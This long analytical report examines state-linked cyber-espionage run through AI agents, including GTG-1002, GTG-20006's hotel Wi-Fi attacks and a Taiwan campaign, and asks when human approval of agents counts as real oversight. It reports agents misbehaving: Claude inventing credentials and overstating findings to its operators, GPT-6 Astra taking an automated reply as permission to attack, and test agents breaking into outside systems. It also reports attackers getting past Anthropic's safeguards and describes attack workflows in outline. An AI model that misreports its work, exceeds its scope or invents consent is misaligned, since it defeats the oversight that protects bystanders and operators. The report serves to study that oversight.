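Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but its descriptions of that work vary. The Anthropic report attributes 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work to Claude and 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" to people, while the blog post attributes 80 to 90 percent of the campaign to Claude. Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security refers to a share of the campaign's tasks, and his spoken statement refers to work that people previously had to do. These quantities are different, since choosing a target, for instance, is part of a campaign but is not usually tactical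 work.

The report says the estimate is based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. The estimate can hardly be a simple count of requests, because Claude made thousands of them at the peak, and four to six human decisions would be well under 1 percent of that number.

In Anthropic's two worked examples, people take 2 of the 16 listed steps in one and 2 of the 11 in the other, or about 13 and 18 percent. Both shares fall within the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic attributes to people, though nothing indicates that the company counted this way. A share of steps is not a very firm measurement, because it would change if someone merged a few of Claude's steps or divided them more finely.

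Graham and Klein also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate may restate the percentage rather than support it separately. If one operator does 10 percent of the work, the whole campaign amounts to ten people's work, and at 20 percent it amounts to five people's work.

Speed is better evidence of how much people decided. Anthropic's post first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to approve every request. But ordinary scanning software is also fast, so the rate does not establish that a model chose each one.

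Klein's evidence for attributing the campaign to China points toward more human involvement. He told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it took lunch breaks. An agent that could work alone for hours would often have carried on through lunch and into the evening. The operators may have started their runs to suit the working day, or the hours may reflect only when they were typing. Claude may also have needed them more often than four to six decisions would suggest.

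The estimate also leaves out work done outside Claude. Anthropic could not see the group planning the campaign, developing most of its framework or reading the stolen documents, so people probably did a larger share of the whole operation than of the part Anthropic could see.

### How many attacks one person could supervise

Anthropic's worked examples also include timings, which allow a rough estimate of how much of Claude's work one operator could oversee. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

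The human share of the cycle is the operator's time divided by the combined time of the operator and the model. In the exploitation example, it ranges from just under 1 percent with the shortest review and longest run (2 of 242 minutes) to about 14 percent with the longest review and shortest run (10 of 70 minutes). The database example gives almost the same range.

While Claude works on one target, its operator can review the results from others. The number of operations one person could supervise is therefore the length of a full cycle divided by the human time in it. That comes to seven operations if each takes ten minutes of human time in a 70-minute cycle, and 121 if each takes two minutes in a 242-minute cycle.

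That range is so wide partly because its ends assume long reviews of short runs and short reviews of long runs. Both are unlikely, since a four-hour run probably produces a longer report than a one-hour run and so takes longer to review. If longer runs get longer reviews, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the time, and one person could supervise between 19 and 31 operations.

| | Finding and exploiting a weakness | Extracting a database |
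|---|---|---|
| Model time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Human time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Human share of the cycle, full range | 0.8–14% | 1.4–14% |
| Operations per person, full range | 7–121 | 7–73 |
| Human share if longer runs get longer reviews | 3–4% | 4–5% |
| Operations per person if longer runs get longer reviews | 25–31 | 19–25 |

These figures are all upper limits. They assume that two reports never arrive at once, that the operator takes no breaks and needs no time to prepare or switch between targets, and that the examples are typical. Anthropic does not say how many operations it timed. At the highest figure, the operator would approve an attack every two minutes all day. The figures also leave out any extra time spent checking Claude's false reports of success. A queue of reports would slow the attacks without stopping them, because an agent can wait for the operator's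 answer.

The timings also fit poorly with Anthropic's estimate of total effort. If people spent 10 to 20 percent of the time, one person could supervise only five to ten operations at once. Time spent choosing targets and checking results might explain the difference, or the percentage may not measure time.

Even at the low end of seven operations each, five people could have supervised attacks on all 30 organisations, and at 25 each, two could have. An agent considerably loosens the limit that human "drivers" placed on the NSA's use of its implants, provided that somebody is willing to make decisions from the agent's summaries.

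### Why effort does not measure authority

Suppose country A had run its whole operation by hand. Operators and analysts would have done nearly all the work over three months, while the commander might have spent an hour reading and signing the order. The commander would clearly have been in charge despite doing far less than 1 percent of the work. An agent that replaced the operators would take over most of their share and leave the commander's almost unchanged.

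Claude can therefore do a high percentage of the work while people keep firm control. Control depends on what a decision can change and on who is able to refuse. An operator who takes two minutes to reject an exploitation plan can end the attack on that target and make hours of Claude's work useless, but those two minutes have no influence if the operator approves the plan without reading it.

Human operators gave the approvals, but they did not hold all the authority. Between approvals, Claude chose which systems to explore, which credentials to try and which data looked valuable. Those choices determined the information operators had when making their own decisions. If Claude had overlooked an important database, the operators would probably not have known there was anything to approve.

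If the invented case had been run like GTG-1002, the connection to the hospital's network would most likely have been found during the credential phase, when only access to particularly sensitive systems needed human approval. Unless the framework or the model classified the hospital's computers as sensitive, the operator might have first learned about them from the summary.

Outside analysts describe the division in similar terms. Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems for their developers, wrote in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that people set objectives and rough constraints while the system handled the mechanics. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that "human orchestration still anchors key elements", but that the balance was shifting towards automation.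 Jeff Sims, quoted by AI Risk Explorer, also thought that people still controlled the key decisions, but expected that machines would soon make those as well.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is a better description than Anthropic's "largely executed without human intervention". People decided whom to attack and whether to break in, while the model made many of the decisions about where to go inside a network and what was worth stealing.

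### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticised the report within days, mostly because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for on their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it offered nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary by an academic expert, pointed out that organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too. It contrasted the report with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. Some critics went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic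 claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. The recipients may therefore be able to check parts of the account that outsiders cannot.

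Publishing the indicators would help establish that the attacks took place and perhaps who was behind them, but internet addresses are of very little help in determining who approved an attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made a more relevant complaint. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that the public still did not know how often people had to intervene, where the model failed, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. Without that information, nobody outside the company can test the 80 to 90 percent figure.

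Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. LeCun had a stake in the issue because Meta had released open-weight models. The Stack also reported that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had backed away from a claim about an earlier model's ability to find software flaws, after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a flaw and its fix.

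Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because it makes Claude look capable and supports the report's argument that defenders need the same abilities. Graham also cited the campaign when he urged Congress to keep advanced chips from China. But the report contains admissions that reflect badly on the company, including that attackers got past its safeguards and that Claude misled its own operators. The human approvals make the story less dramatic, which is a reason to trust the report's account of them somewhat more than the percentage.

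Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build something in-house rather than use an American model, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham's testimony makes that motive less likely, because he said the group routed its activity through a private network to conceal its origin. He also offered a simpler explanation, which is that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent.

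Klein and Graham gave more reasons for the attribution than the original report had. Besides the working hours, they cited the concealment network, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that matched the known interests of Chinese intelligence. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. The technical overlaps probably matter most because working hours are easy to fake, but Anthropic has described the overlaps only in general terms.

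China denied the accusation on 14 November 2025. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Star's headline described the claim as "refuted by China", but Lin offered no evidence against it.

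Later accounts added little independent confirmation. MITRE catalogued the campaign's techniques almost entirely from Anthropic's report and described the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus". Irregular accepted Anthropic's version and analysed its implications.

The general idea that attackers could work this way has better support. Researchers at New York University had already used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported with high confidence that another group, which it believed was linked to China, was using language models, and it published indicators for others to check. A later case of Russian espionage through Claude also makes Anthropic's account more plausible. None of this shows how often GTG-1002's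 operators intervened, which could be determined only from the session logs.

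## How reconnaissance and targeting are handed to a model

People chose the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked, but a model can still make most of the other targeting choices in an operation.

### Four choices

An operation like country A's involves at least four choices: which organisation to attack, which people or suppliers offer a way in, which machines and accounts to pursue once inside, and which stolen material is worth keeping.

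To choose the organisation, a model would need to know what the government wants to find out, what it knows already and how much trouble it will risk. A's ministers have most of this information in their heads. A model could still propose candidates. If asked how to learn B's lowest gas price, it might list the energy ministry, the state gas company and the bank that finances the pipeline, with a reason for each. But someone would have to decide whether the answer was worth a diplomatic dispute.

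Finding people and suppliers takes mostly public information, such as staff directories, conference programmes and procurement notices. The model returns names, contact details and some account of what each person could give access to. State groups already use models for parts of this work. According to SecurityWeek, Basin Castle, a group with links to China, has asked language models to profile high-value targets and draft deceptive messages in local languages. APT42, which Iran backs, has used models including Gemini to find targets' email addresses. In these cases, somebody seems to have picked the targets before the model researched them, though researching people and choosing them are hard to separate.

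To choose the next system or account to try inside a network, the model needs scan results and any credentials the intruders have collected. To sort stolen material, it needs the files and a description of what matters, and it returns a shortlist, a summary or a score.

### Why people hand over the later choices first

The most obvious reason to hand reconnaissance and targeting to a model is the number of choices involved. An operation may start with one ministry, consider 30 people who work with it, find several hundred machines and copy 100,000 files. A committee can choose the ministry in a meeting, but nobody has time to decide on each file.

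The later choices also depend on information that is unavailable when the commander signs the order, such as which server holds the drafts. Nobody can learn that until someone is inside the network, and stopping to ask at every server would make the operation very slow.

An agent that tries a password finds out within seconds whether it works, so it can correct a bad choice of account by itself. A state that picks the wrong ministry to target may take months to find out. Choosing machines and accounts therefore suits an agent best, because it gets quick feedback. Sorting documents has no quick test, and people probably delegate it because there is so much to read and mistakes seem to do them little harm.

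Finally, a minister may have to answer publicly for an attack on B's energy ministry, but probably not for the choice of a particular server. That makes the choice of server easier to delegate, although it isn't always the less serious decision, as with the hospital's network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that people generally stayed heavily involved in selecting targets and reviewing results, while models did much of the work in between. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they may not represent ordinary practice.

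### From one ministry to a hotel abroad

Suppose A's service also gives the early work to an agent. An official enters one target, B's energy ministry, and sets one goal, getting the draft gas contract. The agent finds that the ministry's email is well protected, so it looks for people who handle the draft elsewhere.

The agent identifies the negotiating team from a press photograph. It learns from a published agenda that the next round of talks will be in country C, and from a local news story which hotel B's delegation stayed in last time. The hotel buys its guest Wi-Fi from a small company that also serves 40 other hotels. The agent also finds a translation agency in C that won a contract for the ministry's legal documents. It ranks the routes by their chance of success and risk of discovery, putting the Wi-Fi company first, the translation agency second and the ministry last.

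The order covered only the ministry and its law firm, but the agent's first choice is a company in a country with which A has no dispute. Breaking into that company would also put the guests of 41 hotels at risk. The agent hasn't malfunctioned, and a good analyst might have produced the same ranking. But the analyst would probably have had to ask a superior, who might have called the lawyer. The agent would ask only if someone had told it that a new organisation or country needs approval.

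"The energy ministry" can mean the organisation whose secrets A wants, or the only computers that A's agent may touch. A colleague would usually know which meaning applied. An agent given only a goal and a name may well take the first meaning, since that leaves it more ways to succeed.

A could give the agent a closed list of permitted organisations and have the agent framework block everything else. People would then still choose the organisations, but the agent might return no results. The agent could also propose the Wi-Fi company and wait for the official's approval. A's degree of control would then depend on what the official learned from the proposal, including about the 40 other hotels.

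### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi companies

A Russian espionage group used hotels in much this way. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic gives no confidence level. Its published reasons are that one operator, who used the handle "JackPoterz", speaks Russian, and that the methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

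Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The number covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so it doesn't show how many organisations were breached. It seems to be a very cautious minimum, because the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

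The group's other main interest was drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, targeted a military drone manufacturer, and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days it worked out how the system was built, which parts it contained and which suppliers it depended on. Besides being intelligence about the drone, the names of the suppliers could help the group choose which companies to attack next.

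To reach people indirectly, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It changed their settings so that guests' traffic went to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for Windows computers, Android phones and iPhones. It then combined guest records from hotel management systems with data from the guests' devices to focus its targeting. It was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. That description supports Anthropic's account of the technique but not of who made the decisions.

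In the hotel operation, the attack on the Wi-Fi supplier produced guest records that helped to choose which people to target. A person who approved only that attack would have approved a way of finding victims without knowing who they would be.

Anthropic found that the human behind the group's workflows "engaged primarily" to modify the skills that drove them. In Claude Code, skills are reusable sets of instructions for a task. This would mean the person changed how a whole series of attacks ran instead of directing each one. But the finding may apply only to the phishing part of the operation, because it comes at the end of a passage about AI workflows that registered web domains, set up servers, sent emails and monitored for successful infections.

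Other passages describe a larger human role. Anthropic writes that Claude moved through victims' networks "under the actor's direction", and it cites GTG-20006 as a case in which a human made "each individual targeting decision". But it also reports that the group's scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. These statements are consistent if "targeting decision" means only the choice of a victim, but hard to reconcile if it includes the choice of files.

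| Choice | What Anthropic reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A person made each individual targeting decision, and AI examined the email and remote-access systems of possible victims | Whether the person worked from a list that a model had proposed or ranked |
| People and suppliers | AI gathered public information and built target lists for phishing | Who suggested the Wi-Fi companies, and whether anyone checked the names before emails went out |
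| Machines and accounts | AI ran commands, collected credentials and moved through networks under the actor's direction | Whether "direction" meant approving each step or setting a goal |
| Stolen material | AI extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes, some of it through scheduled jobs | Who decided what was valuable, and how much of it a person read |

Two victims do not fit the group's usual interests: a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping, and a North African technology authority from which the group took more than 300,000 national identity records. The Russian government may have asked for both, or the group's tools may have found an easy way in that somebody then decided to use. Anthropic's report includes no instructions or discussions that would show why the group chose these victims.

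### Chinese groups that build their own frameworks

The evidence about China is more scattered, and much of it concerns groups whose connection to the state is uncertain. Google often describes such groups as "PRC-nexus", meaning they have some link to the People's Republic of China, regardless of who gives them orders.

In September 2026 Google reported that one PRC-nexus espionage group had used Gemini to design an attack framework. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the framework as intended to observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out tasks in unpredictable surroundings. Its planned reconnaissance included identifying the services a machine offered. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets. A second PRC-nexus espionage group experimented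 with a pipeline in which Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex wrote attack code and deceptive emails.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google added in November that it had evidence of a PRC-nexus group building its own automated attack framework, "likely for espionage". This could be one of the two groups from September. Suspected Chinese espionage groups were also testing open-source frameworks. The reports are fairly good evidence that such groups want agents to do reconnaissance, but they don't establish that a framework built by one of these groups has chosen a victim. The functions Google described would examine a target that somebody had already supplied.

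Chinese groups have used models in live operations for narrower tasks. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve their attack code. One of them, Earth Krahang, turned a published demonstration of a software flaw into a tool that scanned the internet for vulnerable servers and helped prioritise them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In another case, an intruder used Claude Code for reconnaissance and credential theft inside a victim's network. TrendAI suspected the Chinese group Earth Lamia, with low confidence.

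GTG-10007 delegated more of its targeting, though Anthropic does not call it state-sponsored. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations. The operators supplied the initial range of targets. AI agents then searched for exposed systems, checked them for known flaws and recorded the results, and Anthropic reports that each round "expanded the target set for the next sweep".

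The same group had 13 agents collecting public material on a schedule, including material from American military websites. Software summarised and scored the material, then delivered the results in the style of an intelligence report. The material matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, which would make sense if the group were a contractor, but also if they were students hoping to impress one. Anthropic also found that the group's hands-on work targeted only victims in China, an odd priority for a foreign espionage service. If that is right, the group must have used its automated workflows to take citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

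An attack on Taiwan in July 2026 shows how far a list of targets can grow. Dream, an Israeli AI company, recovered the attackers' working files. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes how the AI agents started with a single government portal and used the sign-in information it exposed to find 21 connected systems. Over four days the operation spread to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and several government suppliers. Tenable writes that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, but also quotes Kevin Surace, a security executive, as saying that "humans still selected the targets". Both may be right if people chose the Taiwanese government and the agents chose most of the later targets. It is also possible that the original instructions mentioned energy.

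Dream's evidence for a Chinese connection is mainly linguistic. The operators' internal messages were in the simplified characters used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Dream did not link the operation to a state or a named group. Tenable thought a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker slightly more likely than direct state sponsorship, and noted that no second company had confirmed the connection.

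Outsiders would see little if a Chinese service ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. One user's activity came to light by accident because two Chinese AI companies had been secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The user, who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance footage of a tracked person and may not have known that an American company could see it. This was surveillance and not necessarily hacking.

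### CyberStrikeAI against Japan

In October 2026 an unidentified operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security-testing tool, mostly against Japanese organisations. TrendAI found the operator's files on an exposed server. The tool divided the attack among 44 agents, for work ranging from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The system carried out "validation activity", which tests whether a suspected weakness is real, against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator did not necessarily break into all 19.

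Each of these organisations had a report in the same format, with an index of evidence. TrendAI infers from this that the platform produced the reports through a fixed process. A person could read the 19 reports and decide which organisations to pursue, but by then the agents would already have probed all of them.

The published findings do not attribute the activity to any state. The operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, which might suggest a Chinese espionage group. The tool is poor evidence of one, because anyone can download it. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* counted 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Many were in China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which the company considered unsurprising given the tool's origins.

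### Errors in choosing targets

A model can be wrong about who owns a system. Internet records often name the company that hosts a server instead of the customer who uses it, and one address may serve many unrelated websites. Companies also sell subsidiaries whose computers keep their old names. If A's agent found an old server still named after the ministry, it might attack a private firm that had bought the equipment years earlier.

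None of the cases above includes a documented mistake of this kind, but that is weak reassurance, because a mistaken identification of a system's owner would look the same in an agent's log as a correct one. TrendAI's figure for Japan counts only organisations it could identify, so even investigators with the attackers' files may have been unable to name the owners of some systems.

There is better evidence that models overrate what they find. Anthropic reported that in the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The Taiwan agents made a different mistake. They found official documentation for the government's sign-in system, downloaded two sample programs and searched the code for flaws. They identified several possible weaknesses, but Tenable reports that none led to a confirmed break-in. The successful attacks used ordinary faults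 in the live servers.

Even an accurate model will flag a lot of worthless material if valuable documents are rare. Suppose A steals 100,000 files, of which 200 concern the gas price, and a model classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 190 of the useful files and 4,990 of the others, so about one flagged file in 27 will be useful. An analyst would still save a lot of time by reading the 5,180 flagged files instead of all 100,000, but would never see the ten useful files the model rejected.

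Attackers seem to know that they can't assume a model's findings are correct. GTG-10007 told its research agents to require evidence, and CyberStrikeAI's reports included an index of evidence. Such checks work well for a claim that a password opens an account, because a program can try the password. It is harder for a program to test whether a document matters to a minister or whether a Wi-Fi company is an acceptable target.

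### Whether models only speed up old work

Some researchers think little about this is new. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described attackers' gains in reconnaissance as gains in productivity. TrendAI wrote after its investigation in Japan that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although attackers can now try thousands at once. Scanners have looked for vulnerable machines for decades, and analysts have long used software to search stolen documents. Spies also attacked hotel networks before they had language models, so GTG-20006 could have thought of targeting the Wi-Fi companies without a model.

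In the past, people did not always choose each victim either. Another operator in TrendAI's Japanese investigation used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and attacked exposed network devices wherever they turned up. That person chose a type of weakness rather than individual victims, so a model that took over such a campaign would not replace careful human decisions about each organisation.

The objection is strong for techniques but weaker for a targeted operation like country A's. A scanner can detect that a Wi-Fi company's login page is vulnerable, but it cannot work out that the company serves a hotel where B's negotiators will stay next month. Analysts used to make that connection, and there were too few of them to pursue many such ideas. The Taiwan tool did something similar on a smaller scale. Paganini's *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* quotes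 a Financial Times report that the tool continuously ranked possible routes and, when one failed, sent another agent to search the internet for a new approach.

Speed can also change who decides, even if none of the steps is new. If an analyst brings a commander three possible suppliers a month, the commander can ask about each one. An agent could bring 300, and the commander would have to approve them in batches, set a rule for them, or let the agent choose. Records of how many proposed targets people rejected in GTG-20006, and why, would show which of these happened, but Anthropic has not published any.

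## When a human approval amounts to oversight

A human approval amounts to oversight only if the reviewer might have refused and a refusal would have changed what happened. A commander who approves 300 proposed targets in batches has consented, but may have had no influence on what the agent attacks.

A reviewer who would have approved anything the agent proposed was not overseeing the operation. A high approval rate doesn't settle this, because a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will behave the same way until the agent makes a bad proposal.

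For the reviewer to do better than the button at that point, five conditions have to hold:

- the reviewer receives a true account of what the agent is about to do
- the reviewer has the time and skill to judge it
- the reviewer can refuse, and the refusal has an effect
- the agent stays within scope between approvals
- people can recall the operation, meaning that they can stop it and undo whatever is still possible to undo

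### A hospital in a neutral country

Suppose country A's agent is inside the network of the law firm that advises country B's energy ministry, as its order permits. The agent finds an administrator's password and reports that the password should open 40 of the firm's systems. The operator approves the use of the password.

The password actually belongs to an outside IT contractor, and only 34 of the 40 systems are the law firm's. The other six belong to a hospital in country D, which has no part in the dispute but uses the same contractor. Within a minute the agent has logged in to all of them, including the computer that holds the hospital's surgery schedule.

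No one approved entering the hospital's systems, because the operator had only approved the use of a password. A person working by hand could have made the same mistake, since nothing about the password shows that it opens hospital systems. But that person would probably have stopped after the first hospital login, when patients' names appeared on the screen, and would not have entered the other five systems.

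### A true account

The operator approved a login to 40 law-firm systems, but the agent was about to do something else. If the operator had only the agent's description, reading it carefully would not have revealed the difference.

Agents sometimes give their operators false reports. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The operators therefore had to validate its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic didn't publish what share of Claude's reports were wrong, and newer models may behave differently.

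The errors that Anthropic describes made the operation look more successful than it was. They wasted the attackers' time, but a password that doesn't work is unlikely to hurt a bystander. The hospital is in danger because the agent's report omits who owns six of the systems. Anthropic does not discuss omissions, which would be harder to find than invented passwords because they give the operator nothing to test.

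A could make the account more reliable by having the model write less of it. The agent framework could look up the registered owner and country of every address and attach them to the request, regardless of what the model wrote. It could also keep a log that the agent cannot change. Even if the records named the contractor instead of the hospital, the operator would see six addresses in country D and have a reason to ask about them.

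### Time and skill to judge it

If the framework does attach the owners and countries, the six foreign addresses appear in a table of 40 systems, and an operator who spends five minutes on the request has seven and a half seconds for each one. Five minutes is realistic, given that GTG-1002's operators took two to ten minutes to review a plan for a break-in.

People in this position may trust the machine too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The paper warns that this bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

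The largest experiment on this in a security setting gave people about as much time per decision as A's operator would have. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more, with some of the features hidden.

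After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The AI's influence varied with how much people already knew about AI. Participants with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. Because the advice was sometimes right, these figures measure how often the AI swayed people, not how often it misled them.

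*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, comes closer to measuring mistakes. It gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

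Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. The figures for trials in which it was wrong are more relevant to a reviewer facing a bad proposal, and the study's statistical model puts them at 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. If ten bad proposals each had an independent 8.3 percent chance of getting past a reviewer, at least one would get through about 58 percent of the time.

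The cadets also paid more attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their better results, though they did not test this. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and were better at the task to begin with.

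According to the study, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure may be inflated. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet the 516 trials they report for the cadets are about as many as there would be if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. That broader count would include participants who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right and the AI agreed with it.

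Too much distrust of an automated system can kill people. In 1988, Kahn and colleagues write, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. The opposite error killed three people in 2003, in two accidents that Horowitz and Kahn describe. The Patriot air-defence system misidentified aircraft, and its crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Telling A's operator to be more suspicious of the agent would therefore be poor advice unless the operator also had some way to find out when it was wrong.

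The experiments may understate the problem at an approval gate. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator usually sees the agent's conclusion first. The cadet study also measured only whether people followed wrong advice. It could not measure whether they failed to act because a system gave no warning, as A's operator would if the agent never mentioned the hospital. However, an experienced operator with ten minutes and a search engine has advantages over a student with seven seconds.

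A more reliable agent could make its reviewer worse at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the agent name the right owner every day for a month is badly prepared to notice when it gets six wrong in one day.

Longer explanations are not an easy remedy either, because too much explanation can overload readers, as Dotterrer and colleagues report. They also report that explanations work best when the system shows a confidence level. A's service could instead have the operator look up the owners before seeing the agent's answer. It could also plant a few bad proposals among the real ones and count how many the operator catches, which would measure review quality far better than the approval rate.

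Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, not from greater autonomy. This argument applies to an operator who skims an accurate report, but not to one who carefully reads a false report, because the fault is then in the information the software supplied.

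### A refusal that has an effect

If the operator notices the six addresses and refuses, the refusal has to reach the agent before it logs in. GTG-1002's operators approved a break-in only after Claude had tested the attack on the target, and a similar test of the password would already have given the agent access to the hospital's systems. The refusal also has to cover the purpose, not just the request. Otherwise the agent may find a second password for the same hospital and use it under the approval it already has.

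An agent can also treat a reply as consent when no human has given it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed this in a simulation with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model often sent requests for permission before it attacked, which two older OpenAI models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

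Asking for approval is better than not asking, but in that test no person had considered the request. A framework could prevent this by holding the action until a named person approves it and treating silence or any other answer as a refusal.

In a real incident in July 2026, a maintainer's refusal kept malicious code out of a public open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). An agent under test had tried to add the code. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

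That maintainer had two advantages over A's operator. The maintainer could inspect the code itself, while A's operator might see only the agent's summary. The maintainer also had no interest in the attack succeeding, whereas an operator whose unit gets credit for the systems it breaks into has a reason not to look too closely at who owns the thirty-fifth system.

### Staying within scope between approvals

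Even a well-informed approval of one step is of little use if the agent then takes other steps nobody considered. Several agents did this in 2026, though not in state operations.

In July, Hugging Face disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security reports both cases. It also reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed some non-public files.

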